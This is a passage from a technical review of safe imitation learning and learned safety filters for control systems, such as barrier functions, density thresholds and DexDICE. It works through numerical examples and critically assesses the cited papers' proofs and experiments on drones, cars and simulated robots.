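The engineer fits the model to demonstrations from the real system. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the model is accurate on those demonstrations, but not necessarily elsewhere. They assume that known constants limit how fast the model error and the random disturbances can grow with the size of the state. They also assume that paths converge under the expert from every state, including states the expert never visited. Demonstrations alone can't confirm the growth limits or the convergence, so the engineer needs other knowledge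 of the system.

The combined result compares the real system only with the recorded demonstrations, not with what the expert would have done from new starting states. The adaptive controller also requires paths to converge under the clone, but the paper assumes this only for the expert. Gahlawat and colleagues argue that the controller can treat the difference between the clone's policy and the expert's as another disturbance.

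The simulation uses a four-dimensional system and 20 expert trajectories. Under disturbances, the cloned policy became unstable on its own, but adding the adaptive controller kept the gap bounded over 100 runs. This supports dividing the work between the two controllers, though the test covers only one small system whose form suits the theory.

### A margin against an unknown distribution

A bound on the average gap still allows occasional large deviations. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* by Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) therefore adds a safety margin that depends on how much risk the engineer accepts.

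Suppose the planned state is z, and the only thing known about the real state is that its root-mean-square distance from z is at most ρ. In the worst case, the real state is at z with probability 1 − δ and ρ/√δ away with probability δ. The mean squared distance is then δ × ρ²/δ = ρ², which satisfies the bound. To guard against this case, the plan must stay ρ/√δ away from the limit.

With several limits, the method divides the permitted risk equally among them. For two limits and a total risk of 5%, each gets 2.5%, and the margin is about 6.3ρ. Reducing the total risk to 1% increases the margin to about 14ρ. The method is called *distributionally robust* because the margin works for every distribution within the given distance.

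Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use this margin during training to penalize the clone when its next planned state comes too close to a limit. The penalty does not guarantee safety, because a clone with a small penalty can still score better overall if it imitates the expert more closely.

They also train the clone to match the expert at disturbed states near the demonstrations. Since the expert's actions there are unknown, they extrapolate from the nearest recorded action and its derivative. In the running example, extrapolating from x = 0.1 gives an action of −0.084 at x = 0.12, which is correct because the expert's rule is linear there. Extrapolation would fail if the expert behaved differently just beyond the recorded states.

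### The drone study

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan test the method on a simulated drone that follows a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8. Neither horizontal coordinate may exceed 0.8, so if the circle is centred on the origin, the expert's path touches both limits and leaves no margin. The clone learned from ten expert trajectories of 150 points each, all recorded without disturbances. It sets the desired path, and a conventional low-level controller steers the drone along it. The tests add random noise and wave-like disturbances with random strengths and frequencies.

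| Controller | Disturbances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor series clone | No | Follows the circle but enters the unsafe region |
| Taylor series clone | Yes | Drifts away from the circle and enters the unsafe region |
| Taylor series clone with adaptive controller | Yes | Stays closer to the circle but enters the unsafe region |
| Clone trained with the new penalties, with adaptive controller | Yes | Follows the circle but turns away from the limits |

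The third row shows that when the expert leaves no margin, even a small disturbance can push the drone over the limit, however closely the clone follows the expert's path.

The last controller adds both training at disturbed states and the safety penalty, so the study doesn't show how much each contributes. A simpler clone trained on a slightly smaller circle might also have stayed safe, but the study doesn't test one. It presents the runs as plots and gives no failure rates.

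Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose the size of ρ empirically. The theoretical value depends on how the system behaves under the clone, but training the clone already requires ρ. This resembles the circular reasoning in the first example, but here no proof resolves it, and they leave the problem to future work. They also make a smaller mistake in calculating the part of ρ that comes from random noise. Their proof bounds the squared distance but treats the result as the distance itself. If the squared distance is 0.01, the correct value is 0.1, ten times larger. The simulation doesn't use the calculated value, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

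### When the error bound is wrong

If the true error exceeds the assumed bound, the resulting deviation can be much larger than the excess. Suppose the plan holds z at 0.08 and the clone errs outward by 0.015 instead of the assumed 0.01. After two steps x is 0.1025, just outside the covered range. If the clone still corrects deviations there with the same accuracy, x never exceeds 0.11. If it outputs zero beyond 0.1, x grows by a fifth each step and passes 1.5 fifteen steps later.

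Underestimating the error by 0.005 can therefore lead to complete failure. Once the system leaves the covered range, the induction no longer applies, and the outcome depends on behaviour that the data don't determine. Overestimating how strongly the expert corrects deviations can have the same effect. If deviations shrink to 0.6 of their size at each step instead of 0.5, an error of 0.01 per step can build up to 0.025 and take x to 0.105.

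A barrier function can make such mistakes less damaging. In the continuous-time example, suppose the true model error exceeds the assumed bound by 0.01. The filter then ensures only that h changes at a rate of at least −h − 0.01. At h = −0.01 this minimum rate is zero, so h can't fall any further, and x stays below about 0.09. The system can leave the certified region, but it remains within the demonstrated region, where the filter still works. Lindemann and colleagues point to research on "input-to-state safety", a way to calculate how far a system can go outside its safe region for a given amount of uncertainty.

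Statistical bounds can fail if the system is used differently from how it was tested. The 99% figure for the chemical reactor applies to starting states spread evenly over the allowed region. If the real system, with the same network and reactor, started ten times as often in the states where the network performs badly, up to 10% of runs could lack the guarantee.

Many of the bounds used in experiments are estimates. In their driving simulation, Lindemann and colleagues set the bounds on the model errors to 0.1, and one run on an unfamiliar course ended in a collision. They don't give the cause, so the collision isn't evidence that the bounds were too small. But the proof can't rule out a collision on that course unless someone has verified the bounds there.

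## Finding the edge in a data set and treating what lies beyond it as unsafe

In the one-dimensional system, the layer N of supposedly unsafe states consists of two short intervals, so an engineer can place samples in them by hand. Recordings of a car form an irregular cloud of points in four or more dimensions, which nobody can outline by hand. Random sampling would work if N had a simple shape or a computer could quickly test whether a state belongs to it, but Lindemann and colleagues note that neither is generally true. In their 2021 paper, they therefore take the unsafe samples from the demonstrations, using an algorithm that finds the recorded states at the edge of the data and relabels them as unsafe.

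### Counting reverse neighbours

The algorithm has two settings, a number of neighbours k and a threshold η. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of recorded states.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each state.
3. For each state, count how many other states have it among their k nearest neighbours. These are its *reverse neighbours*.
4. Relabel every state with η or fewer reverse neighbours as unsafe.

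A state's count is the number of other states that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because each state has exactly k nearest neighbours. A state at the edge of the data usually has a low count, because the other states are on one side of it rather than all around it, and most of them have closer neighbours further in.

Take six recorded states of the one-dimensional system, with k = 2:

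| State | Two nearest neighbours | Reverse neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.05 and −0.01 | 1 |
| −0.05 | −0.01 and −0.1 | 2 |
| −0.01 | 0.02 and −0.05 | 3 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 and 0.055 | 3 |
| 0.055 | 0.02 and 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 and 0.02 | 1 |

With η = 1, the algorithm relabels −0.1 and 0.1, which are the two ends. With η = 2, it also relabels −0.05 and 0.055, leaving only two safe states.

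### What the relabelling discards

The expert handled both ends of the demonstrated range without difficulty. With η = 1, the relabelling alone shrinks the span of states labelled safe by almost half, from 0.2 to 0.105.

The buffer then removes the positivity constraint from more states. With the slacks from the earlier example (γ_safe = 0.02, γ_unsafe = 0.04 and L = 1), h must be positive only at states at least 0.06 from every unsafe sample. The state 0.055 is 0.045 from the unsafe sample at 0.1, and −0.05 is 0.05 from the one at −0.1, so both are exempt, leaving the constraint on only two of the six states. A layer placed by hand would lie outside the data, and the buffer would start further out.

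The relabelled states remain useful in one respect: as in the buffer, the derivative constraint still applies to them.

Relabelling affects rare recoveries most. Suppose 20 recorded states come from a single recovery, far from a dense cluster of thousands of others, and k is 200. Every state in the cluster has 200 closer neighbours within the cluster, so each of the 20 has at most 19 reverse neighbours, compared with an average of 200. The algorithm would almost certainly relabel all 20. Yet Lindemann and colleagues ask for demonstrations of this kind, because they show how to move away from danger.

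### The relabelled states must enclose the rest

The proof that the certified region lies inside the demonstrated region requires N to surround it completely, and relabelling the states with low counts does not ensure this. Suppose many recordings start near 0.1, and the six states are −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.09, 0.095 and 0.1. With k = 2, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2, so with η = 1 the algorithm relabels only −0.1. It misses the true edge at 0.1 because the three states on the right are close together and are one another's nearest neighbours.

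Then h need not be negative on the right, so a filter based on h may let x grow past 0.1. Raising η to 2 relabels 0.1, but it also relabels every other state except 0.09.

In more than one dimension, the relabelled states can also leave gaps between them. Suppose 20 of them are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.3. Neighbouring points are about 0.094 apart, so discs of radius ε̄ around them cover the circle only if ε̄ is at least about 0.047. The proof also requires ε̄ to be below γ_unsafe/L, so if γ_unsafe is 0.05, the slope of h near these points must stay below about 1.07. A steeper h would need more points or a larger γ_unsafe.

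Lindemann and colleagues suggest generating extra samples near the relabelled states to fill the gaps. To estimate ε̄, they propose measuring the distance from each recorded state to the nearest relabelled one and taking the maximum or the average. The average is risky because the proof depends on the largest gap.

The engineer retrains until the conditions of the theorem hold "satisfactorily", though Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that meeting all of them may not be possible in practice. The conditions are also hard to check when a neural network is used. Computing the network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. The derivative condition depends on a bound on how fast the network's slope changes, and the only general method Lindemann and colleagues know for finding one relies on sampling.

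### The driving experiment

Lindemann and colleagues tested the procedure in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane by following a series of waypoints. A built-in controller set the speed, and the learned barrier function governed only the steering. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the path and the angle between the car's heading and the path. The expert was a conventional feedback controller that knew the exact state. The training data came from a left turn on one course.

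With k = 200, they chose η so that the algorithm relabelled 40% of the recorded states, all of which the expert had driven through safely. They set γ_safe and γ_unsafe to 0.05, γ_dyn to 0.01 and α(h) = h, so the expert's action at a relabelled state must raise h at a rate of at least 0.06, plus an allowance for model error. Driving parallel to the path can violate this requirement, as circling near the edge of the ring would, which may be one reason the conditions are hard to meet.

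The barrier function was a small neural network with layers of 32 and 16 units. At each moment, the controller applied the smallest steering input that satisfied the barrier condition. The barrier function alone had to keep the car near the path, because the controller was not correcting a cloned policy.

For each starting state, Lindemann and colleagues compared the car's largest sideways deviation under the learned controller with its largest under the expert. They did this on the training course and on a second course that had supplied no data. They gave the one collision, which happened on the second course, a default score of 2.5. They present the other results as colour maps and report neither an average nor the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a collision rate.

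In another version, an 18-layer image network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard camera images, while the controller received the exact values of the other three numbers. The filter allowed for an estimation error of up to 0.1. The learned controller fell further behind the expert, which still knew the exact state.

For the camera version, Lindemann and colleagues also set the Lipschitz bounds in the barrier condition to fixed values. The theorem applies only if those values are true upper bounds. They reported the car's deviations and collisions but not whether the conditions held, so the results do not certify any region as safe.

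### Unsafe examples from unlikely actions

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) object that proofs of this kind assume data dense enough to cover every state in which the system will operate. The objection is partly right, because the proofs do need dense data. But they prove, rather than assume, that the filter keeps the system near the data if the conditions hold and the system starts in the certified region.

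Several newer methods drop the density requirement, so the theorem no longer applies to them. They train on examples or penalties beyond the data and rely on tests to show that the result works. Without such examples or penalties, a learned function may be positive where there is no data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that learned filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

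*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses a cloned policy to generate the unsafe examples. The policy must assign a probability density to every possible action. At each recorded state, the algorithm samples random actions. If the policy gives an action a density below a threshold p, the algorithm labels the resulting state unsafe. It then trains a barrier function on these unsafe states and the recorded states, which it labels safe. The threshold applies to actions, unlike the likelihood thresholds on states that engineers also use to define coverage.

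Suppose that at x = 0.05 the clone's actions follow a bell curve centred on −0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that p is 0.001. The action 0.1 has a density far below the threshold and leads to x = 0.16, so that state becomes an unsafe example. An engineer would otherwise have to label such states by hand.

An unlikely action can lead to a familiar state. The action −0.09 also has a density below the threshold, about 0.00001, but it leads to −0.03, in the middle of the demonstrated range. The training set then labels −0.03 as unsafe, even though it contains recorded safe states at almost the same place.

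Every unsafe example is one step away from a recorded state. In the one-dimensional system, the examples cannot lie beyond 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.32, and they are not guaranteed to enclose the data. Castañeda and colleagues therefore describe their filter as encouraging the system to stay near the demonstrations.

### Lowering the barrier value without a label

Tabbara and Sibai only require their *conservative control barrier functions* to take lower values at unfamiliar states than at familiar ones, without labelling the unfamiliar states unsafe. They start from recorded safe and unsafe trajectories in which every state is labelled, and learn a model of the dynamics from the same data.

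Most of the training loss is standard. It penalises low values of h at safe states, high values at unsafe ones and violations of the barrier condition. The new term works as follows. At each safe recorded state, the algorithm samples actions evenly from the permitted range and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It then penalises

τ × ln(sum of exp(h/τ) over the predicted states) − h(recorded next state).

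The first part is a *soft maximum*, a smooth quantity that approaches the largest value of h as τ gets smaller. Training therefore lowers h fastest at the predicted states where it is highest. For example, if h is 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 at three predicted states and τ is 0.7, as in the navigation experiments, training pushes the first value down about twice as hard as the third.

From x = 0.05, the permitted actions lead to states between −0.14 and 0.26. The penalty lowers h throughout this range, but the recorded safe states between −0.1 and 0.1 raise it again. Beyond 0.1, there are no recorded safe states to offset the penalty, so h falls.

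The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method that trains a policy from fixed data and lowers the estimated value of actions missing from those data. Tabbara and Sibai's one change is that their optimiser treats h at the recorded next state as a constant, so it can reduce the penalty only by lowering h at the sampled states, not by raising h at the recorded one. When they removed this change in a navigation task with camera images, the average share of runs with a collision rose from 1.3% to 46.7%. Removing it made no difference to collisions in a simpler version of the task without images.

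### A filter changes which states the system visits

Tabbara and Sibai point out that a safety filter creates a problem for itself by changing the policy's actions, which leads the system to states different from those in the training data.

The one-dimensional system shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a filter uses the barrier function h = 0.08 − |x| with γ = 0.5, and the policy always proposes u = 0. From x = 0.04, the state grows to 0.048 and then 0.0576. The filter then intervenes, and x moves to 0.0688, 0.0744 and 0.0772. By the seventh step x is above 0.079, and it stays there, whereas the expert would have brought it back towards zero. The filter thus holds the system where a learned barrier function has the least data, since only 5% of the expert's recorded states lie beyond 0.05.

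The usual remedy is to run the filter, label the new trajectories as safe or unsafe, and retrain, repeating until the states in training match those in use. Standard statistical bounds can then give an upper limit on the probability that the filter is wrong. But each round requires new runs with an unfinished filter, which may be expensive or dangerous. Conservative barrier functions are meant to reduce the problem using only the original data.

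### The comparison across four environments

Tabbara and Sibai compared three kinds of learned barrier function in four simulated environments. The "ordinary" kind is trained the same way as the conservative one, but without the new penalty.

In two environments, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. It observed either its position or a 64-by-64-pixel overhead image. The training sets contained 2,000 and 3,000 trajectories, and each combination of policy and filter ran 500 times with positions and 50 times with images.

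The other two environments were Swimmer and Hopper, simulated robots that must move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. Their states have 8 and 11 dimensions. For each of five policies, Tabbara and Sibai trained three barrier functions of each kind and ran each one 20 times. They report the number of unsafe steps divided by 20, but the table shows the undivided number.

| Environment and measure | No filter | Ordinary | In-distribution | Conservative |
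|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation by position: runs with a collision | 14.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Navigation by position: runs that reach the goal | 94.9% | 94.5% | 8.7% | 94.1% |
| Navigation by image: runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Navigation by image: runs that reach the goal | 95% | 73% | 97% | 90% |
| Swimmer: unsafe steps per run | 30 | 47 | 102 | 12 |
| Swimmer: reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
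| Hopper: unsafe steps per run | 15 | 8 | 45 | 6 |
| Hopper: reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The navigation rows average over two cloned policies, one trained on all the trajectories and one on only the safe ones. A third policy is a conventional controller that steers towards the goal, and it has no results without a filter. With images, its collision rate was 20% with the ordinary filter, 80% with the in-distribution filter and 4% with the conservative filter. With the conservative filter, it reached the goal in only 58% of runs.

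The conservative filter had the best or joint best average safety in every environment and reduced task performance slightly. Tabbara and Sibai call an agent safe if its cost is below 1, which allows up to 19 unsafe steps per run. Even by this standard, one of the five policies was still unsafe in both robot environments, with 28 unsafe steps in Swimmer and 23 in Hopper.

Some filters made the system less safe than it was without one. In Swimmer, the ordinary filter raised the number of unsafe steps from 30 to 47. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filter may have shifted the distribution of states more in Swimmer than in Hopper, where it helped. They also observe that an unverified barrier function can be wrong for some combinations of state and action, and that the policy determines which combinations arise. A test with one policy is therefore weak evidence that a filter will make another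 policy safer.

The in-distribution filter probably did poorly in navigation by position because of the conflicting labels described above. The training trajectories lay close together, so many examples labeled unsafe overlapped with safe states from other trajectories. Images from different trajectories are further apart, and the filter did better with them.

The comparison has limits. Tabbara and Sibai developed the conservative method themselves. They trained all three kinds with the same general settings, although they report that the in-distribution kind is sensitive to p and often needs other settings adjusted when p changes. For Swimmer and Hopper, they also picked the best settings and the best saved versions before averaging, so all of those results may be somewhat optimistic.

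### When more unsafe labels make a system less safe

To test whether a better choice of p would have made the in-distribution filter work, Tabbara and Sibai tried values of 0.1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ in the two robot environments, each with a medium-sized and a large network. In all twelve combinations, the average number of unsafe steps was higher than with no filter. The difference was smallest for the large network in Hopper with p = 0.1, which averaged 15.4 unsafe steps with the filter and 14.8 without it.

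They also tested an extreme version that treats every state reached by a random action as unsafe, however likely the action is. If extra caution always helped, this filter should have been the safest. Instead, the average number of unsafe steps rose in every case:

| Environment | No filter | Extreme labels, medium network | Extreme labels, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30 | 138 | 133 |
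| Hopper | 15 | 20 | 38 |

This probably happens because neighbouring states receive opposite labels. A network cannot fit both well, so h may have the wrong sign or slope even at familiar states, and the filter can then push the system in the wrong direction.

In the theorem of Robey and colleagues, a false unsafe label only restricts movement, because labels that conflict too much yield no certificate. This may not hold for a network trained with penalties, which always produces some function, even when the labels are inconsistent.

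A filter or policy can also stay safe by doing very little. Tabbara and Sibai included FISOR, which trains a policy from fixed data under a strict safety constraint. FISOR averaged less than one unsafe step per run in both robot environments, but its reward was −0.08 in Swimmer and 0.08 in Hopper. Tabbara and Sibai state that their own method has no formal guarantee of safety or of avoiding unfamiliar states.

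### Extending the safe label outwards

Treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe excludes many from which the system could recover. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) try to identify some of these states from imperfect recordings, including runs that end in a crash. In their simulations, the collision is labeled unsafe, but the nine steps (1.8 seconds) before it start unlabeled because nobody knows when the crash became unavoidable.

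The algorithm labels such a state as safe if it can find an action that leads to a familiar state with a positive barrier value. Otherwise it labels the state as unsafe. A state counts as familiar only if two classifiers both accept it as safe, one requiring a score above 0.1 and the other a score above 0.9. Another network proposes the action to test.

In the one-dimensional system, the full correction takes x = 0.25 to 0.1. If the recordings contain unlabelled states up to 0.25, the algorithm can therefore label them as safe. If it then treats these states as familiar, it can label states up to 0.375 as safe, because the full correction takes 0.375 to 0.25. With enough unlabelled data and an exact model, the edge of the safe region would approach 1.0, the true limit of recovery, over repeated rounds.

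An incorrect safe label can spread in the same way, so Yu and colleagues wait until the 200th of 2,000 training rounds to start labelling, so that the first labels don't come from an untrained function. They report that their method avoids moving obstacles more safely and less cautiously than existing methods, but say they do not aim for a complete safety guarantee.

### Barrier functions that separate the expert from a learner

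*Adversarial imitation* is another source of unsafe examples. It trains a learner together with a discriminator, a function that distinguishes the learner's states from the expert's. The learner receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's, so it gradually becomes more like the expert. Unlike behaviour cloning, this requires many runs in the environment or a simulator.

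Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build the discriminator from a barrier function. It scores a move from one state to the next by

h(next state) − h(current state) + α(h(current state)),

which is the amount by which the move satisfies the barrier condition. Training treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's states as unsafe. The method needs no recorded actions and no safety labels.

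The assumption that the learner's states are unsafe is false for many of them, and it becomes less accurate as the learner gets better at copying the expert. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, the same states would be labeled both safe and unsafe, and no function could satisfy both labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and note that an engineer who knows some of the safety rules could treat the learner's safe states as safe, or use the smaller of a hand-written barrier function and the learned one.

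The new discriminator was added to three existing methods: GAIL and AIRL, which train a policy, and MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. The simulated test placed a small race car in a maze with a wall in a position not used in training. The hardware test used a real one-tenth-scale car, with five trials in each of four obstacle layouts. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the car and the obstacles.

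| Method | Simulation: collisions | Hardware: collisions | Hardware: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AIRL with barrier | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The MPAIL results are the most persuasive, because on hardware the car collided less and reached the goal more often. In simulation, however, its average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.338. GAIL with the barrier function avoided every obstacle but reached the goal only once, so its record is weak evidence of safe driving. Plain AIRL also had no collisions in simulation, which Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute to its reward structure.

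Twenty trials is also a small sample. Even if the trials were independent, zero collisions would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

Vishwakarma and colleagues emphasise that the barrier function recognises obstacles that are absent from the expert's data. It can do so partly because the discriminator receives both the car's position and a number that indicates whether an obstacle occupies the spot under the car. In training, the learner ran into walls and the training procedure labelled those states as unsafe, so the function could learn to associate an occupied spot with danger. The test therefore shows that the function can handle familiar hazards in new places, but not that it would recognise a hazard that this input doesn't register, such as a slippery floor.

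The learner also has to collide to supply these examples, and collisions kept accumulating during training, though more slowly for some values of α than others. The team therefore trained in simulation before using the real car.

The paper proves that, for an idealised class of functions, the method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind an expert's behaviour. This proof concerns the training objective and does not show that the trained function satisfies the barrier condition in every state. Vishwakarma and colleagues expect the method to be too cautious when the expert demonstrates only a few of the valid ways to do a task, because it may suppress safe alternatives that the expert never used.

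## Thresholds on how likely a state is under the demonstrations

A margin can also be a minimum likelihood. The engineer trains a *density model*, which estimates how common each state-action pair is in the recordings, and allows only pairs whose likelihood is at least c. Raising c excludes more of the rarely visited edge of the data, much as shrinking moves a border inward. In-distribution barrier functions use a similar threshold to create unsafe labels, but here the threshold directly determines what the system may do.

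### Likely states that lead to unlikely ones

A density model contains no information about the dynamics. A pair can therefore pass the threshold even though every path from it leads to pairs that fail. Suppose a system has four states, A to D, and the recordings contain only five pairs:

| State and action | Next state | Share of recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | C | 20% |
| A, right | B | 30% |
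| B, forward | D | 28% |
| C, stay | C | 20% |
| D, stay | D | 2% |

The share at D is low because most recordings end when the system arrives there. With a threshold of 10%, both actions at A pass, and "right" is the more common one. "Forward" also passes at B. But at D, two steps after the mistake at A, the only recorded action has a share of 2%, so the check fails for the first time and the system has no permitted action left.

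Looking further ahead does not eliminate the problem. A planner that checks three actions in advance would notice D from A, but would miss it if there were one more state on the way. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proves that for every planning horizon H there is a data set on which this check fails, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the true likelihoods.

In their example, the system moves along the whole numbers and earns a reward for moving right. Each state-action pair on the way makes up 1/(2(H + 1)) of the demonstration data, or about 4.5% for H = 10. At the right-hand end, the demonstrator tried one random action and stopped. The end state is as common as the states before it, so a threshold on states alone would accept it. But with 1,000 possible actions, each action at the end state would make up only about 0.0045% of the data.

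### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues correct this by scoring each pair by the lowest likelihood that the system would meet on the best path from it. They call the score a *Lyapunov density model*, after the Lyapunov functions of control theory, which assign each state an energy that some action can always keep from rising. The score G is a negative logarithm, so a higher value means a less likely pair:

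G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}.

Here P(s, a) is the likelihood of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the next action. The minimum picks the best continuation, and the maximum keeps the worst value on that path.

To calculate G, the algorithm starts with −log P and applies the formula repeatedly. In the four-state example, written as shares instead of logarithms, two rounds are enough:

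| Pair | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A, right | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| B, forward | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| C, stay | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D, stay | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A threshold of 10% on the final column permits only "left" at A, and the system can then stay at C forever.

The general guarantee follows from the formula. If a pair has G ≤ −log c, then some action in the next state also has G ≤ −log c, because G is at least as large as the lowest G available there. By induction, the system can always stay in the set of such pairs. G is never below −log P, so every pair in the set has a likelihood of at least c. Kang and colleagues prove that, under a continuity condition, the exact solution gives the largest set with this guarantee. This set corresponds to the recoverable range, and the set defined by the plain likelihood threshold corresponds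 to the safe set.

How much smaller the set is depends on who made the recordings. Suppose they cover states between −0.1 and 0.1 evenly, but the actions are random and the threshold excludes actions larger than 0.01. From x = 0.08, the strongest permitted correction leads to 1.2 × 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.086, so x drifts out of the range. The system can stay in the range only if it starts within 0.05 of zero, where a correction of at most 0.01 can cancel the growth. The expert's recordings don't have this problem, because every recorded action leads back towards more common states. Kang and colleagues find the same contrast in a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards without control. Random actions leave only a very small set at a high threshold, while recordings of a stabilising controller keep most of the likely region.

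### How model error weakens the guarantee

In practice, the engineer knows neither P nor the dynamics and has to learn G from recorded transitions. Kang and colleagues first train a density model, then train a neural network for G together with a policy that looks for the action with the lowest G. They add a penalty from conservative Q-learning to keep the network from underestimating G for unfamiliar actions. Their analysis also uses a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes unlikely pairs in the distant future count for less.

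For systems with separate, countable states and actions, they prove that if the learned G of the first pair is at most −log c, some sequence of later actions satisfies, at every step t,

log P ≥ γ^(−t) × [log c − R × ε × e^(ε_p)/(c(1 − γ))] − ε_p.

ε is the average error in fitting G, and ε_p is the largest error in the density model's log-likelihood. R is the largest factor by which the likelihood can rise along any path. The bound assumes that training has run for enough rounds to settle.

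If c = 0.1, γ = 0.99, R = 10, ε = 0.0001 and ε_p = 0.1, the guaranteed likelihood is 3% at the start, 0.3% after 50 steps and 0.008% after 100. These are worst cases, but even small errors leave little of the original 10%. Kang and colleagues also give a version of the guarantee without discounting, which does not decay over time. It applies if G and the plain density model are almost equal after a fixed number of steps.

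The threshold c appears in the denominator because ε is an average over the data. A pair that makes up 2% of the data can have an error 50 times the average if the other errors are small enough. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare pairs, which are the most important to place on the correct side of the threshold.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a model of blood glucose control. A planner that used a learned dynamics model and had to keep G below a threshold earned more reward in all three tasks than planners limited by a plain density threshold or by disagreement between several learned models, and more than a planner with no limit. The comparison used the best threshold for each method, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance. The hopper fell over when the threshold was low, reached its goal when it was medium, and stood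 still when it was high.

### DexDICE: a boundary from cautious demonstrations

A likely pair may still be unsafe, since an expert may take risks often. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two sets of demonstrations. One comes from a cautious expert who follows the safety rules but may be slow, and the other from a fast expert who may break them. A larger unlabelled pool contains both sets and other recordings. The aim is to imitate the fast expert as closely as possible while using only pairs that the cautious expert also uses.

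Earlier methods penalised any difference from the cautious expert's distribution, so the policy also copied the expert's slowness. DexDICE restricts which pairs the policy may use, but not how often it uses them.

It also handles dead ends like D. The optimisation sets how often the policy visits each pair over time, and these frequencies have to agree with the dynamics. In the four-state example, a policy that goes right at A must eventually visit D, so going right breaks the constraint if D is outside the permitted set.

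To estimate the permitted set, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the cautious recordings from the pool. With perfect training, its score for a pair would be

d_S/(d_S + d_U),

where d_S is the pair's likelihood in the cautious recordings and d_U its likelihood in the pool. A classifier of this kind is easier to train in high dimensions than a density model. The score is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, which multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor and so avoids the problem with density thresholds described earlier.

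Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and the recordings contain four kinds of pair:

| Pair | Share of cautious recordings | Share of pool | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, far from obstacle | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Fast, far from obstacle | 9.5% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Slow, close to obstacle | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Fast, close to obstacle | 0% | 40% | 0 |

The engineer chooses κ, the share of cautious pairs that the threshold may reject. The algorithm sorts the scores of all recorded cautious pairs and sets the threshold so that a share κ of them are at or below it. With κ = 1%, the threshold falls in the second row, at 0.32. The policy may then pass the obstacle at either speed, but only at a distance. The threshold rejects the slow, close pairs even though the cautious expert used them.

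The calibration uses the same cautious recordings that trained the classifier. A classifier often scores its training examples higher than new ones, so the true share of safe pairs it rejects may exceed κ.

### What the DexDICE theorem proves

The theorem relies on the zero in the last row. If the pool contains a pair that the cautious expert never uses, that pair's ideal score is exactly zero. If the trained score is never off by more than ε, such a pair scores at most ε, and any threshold above ε rejects it. With ε = 0.02, the fast, close pairs would score at most 0.02, so the threshold of at least 0.30 would reject them.

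For the threshold to be high enough, few cautious pairs may have low scores. Let μ be the lowest ideal score among pairs that the cautious expert uses reasonably often, and κ₀ the share of cautious pairs with an ideal score of μ or less. The theorem requires μ > 2ε and

κ > κ₀ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of cautious pairs and δ the permitted chance of failure. Under these and some further conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that uses only accepted pairs never enters the "unsafe region". Seo and colleagues define that region as all the pairs that can occur in the pool but that the cautious expert never uses.

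The condition on κ is hard to meet at κ = 1%, the value used in the main experiments. For δ = 5%, the square root alone falls below 1% only if n is above about 18,400, so the ten cautious recordings in each task would need more than 1,800 steps each, even if κ₀ were zero. The proof also treats the pairs as independent, although consecutive steps of a recording usually resemble each other.

One gap is that the theorem applies to an ideal policy that never uses a rejected pair, but DexDICE extracts its actual policy by weighted behaviour cloning. That policy samples actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues can replace each proposed action with an accepted one during operation. This greatly reduces the mismatch but can't remove it in general, because the system may reach a state with no accepted action, or a limited search may fail to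 find one that exists.

Another limitation is that pairs the expert never uses are not necessarily dangerous, as in inverse constraint learning. Staying inside the permitted set guarantees safety only if everything the cautious expert does is safe, which Seo and colleagues explicitly assume. Their benchmark may not satisfy this assumption, because it counts a recording as safe if its total cost stays below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, even if some steps are unsafe.

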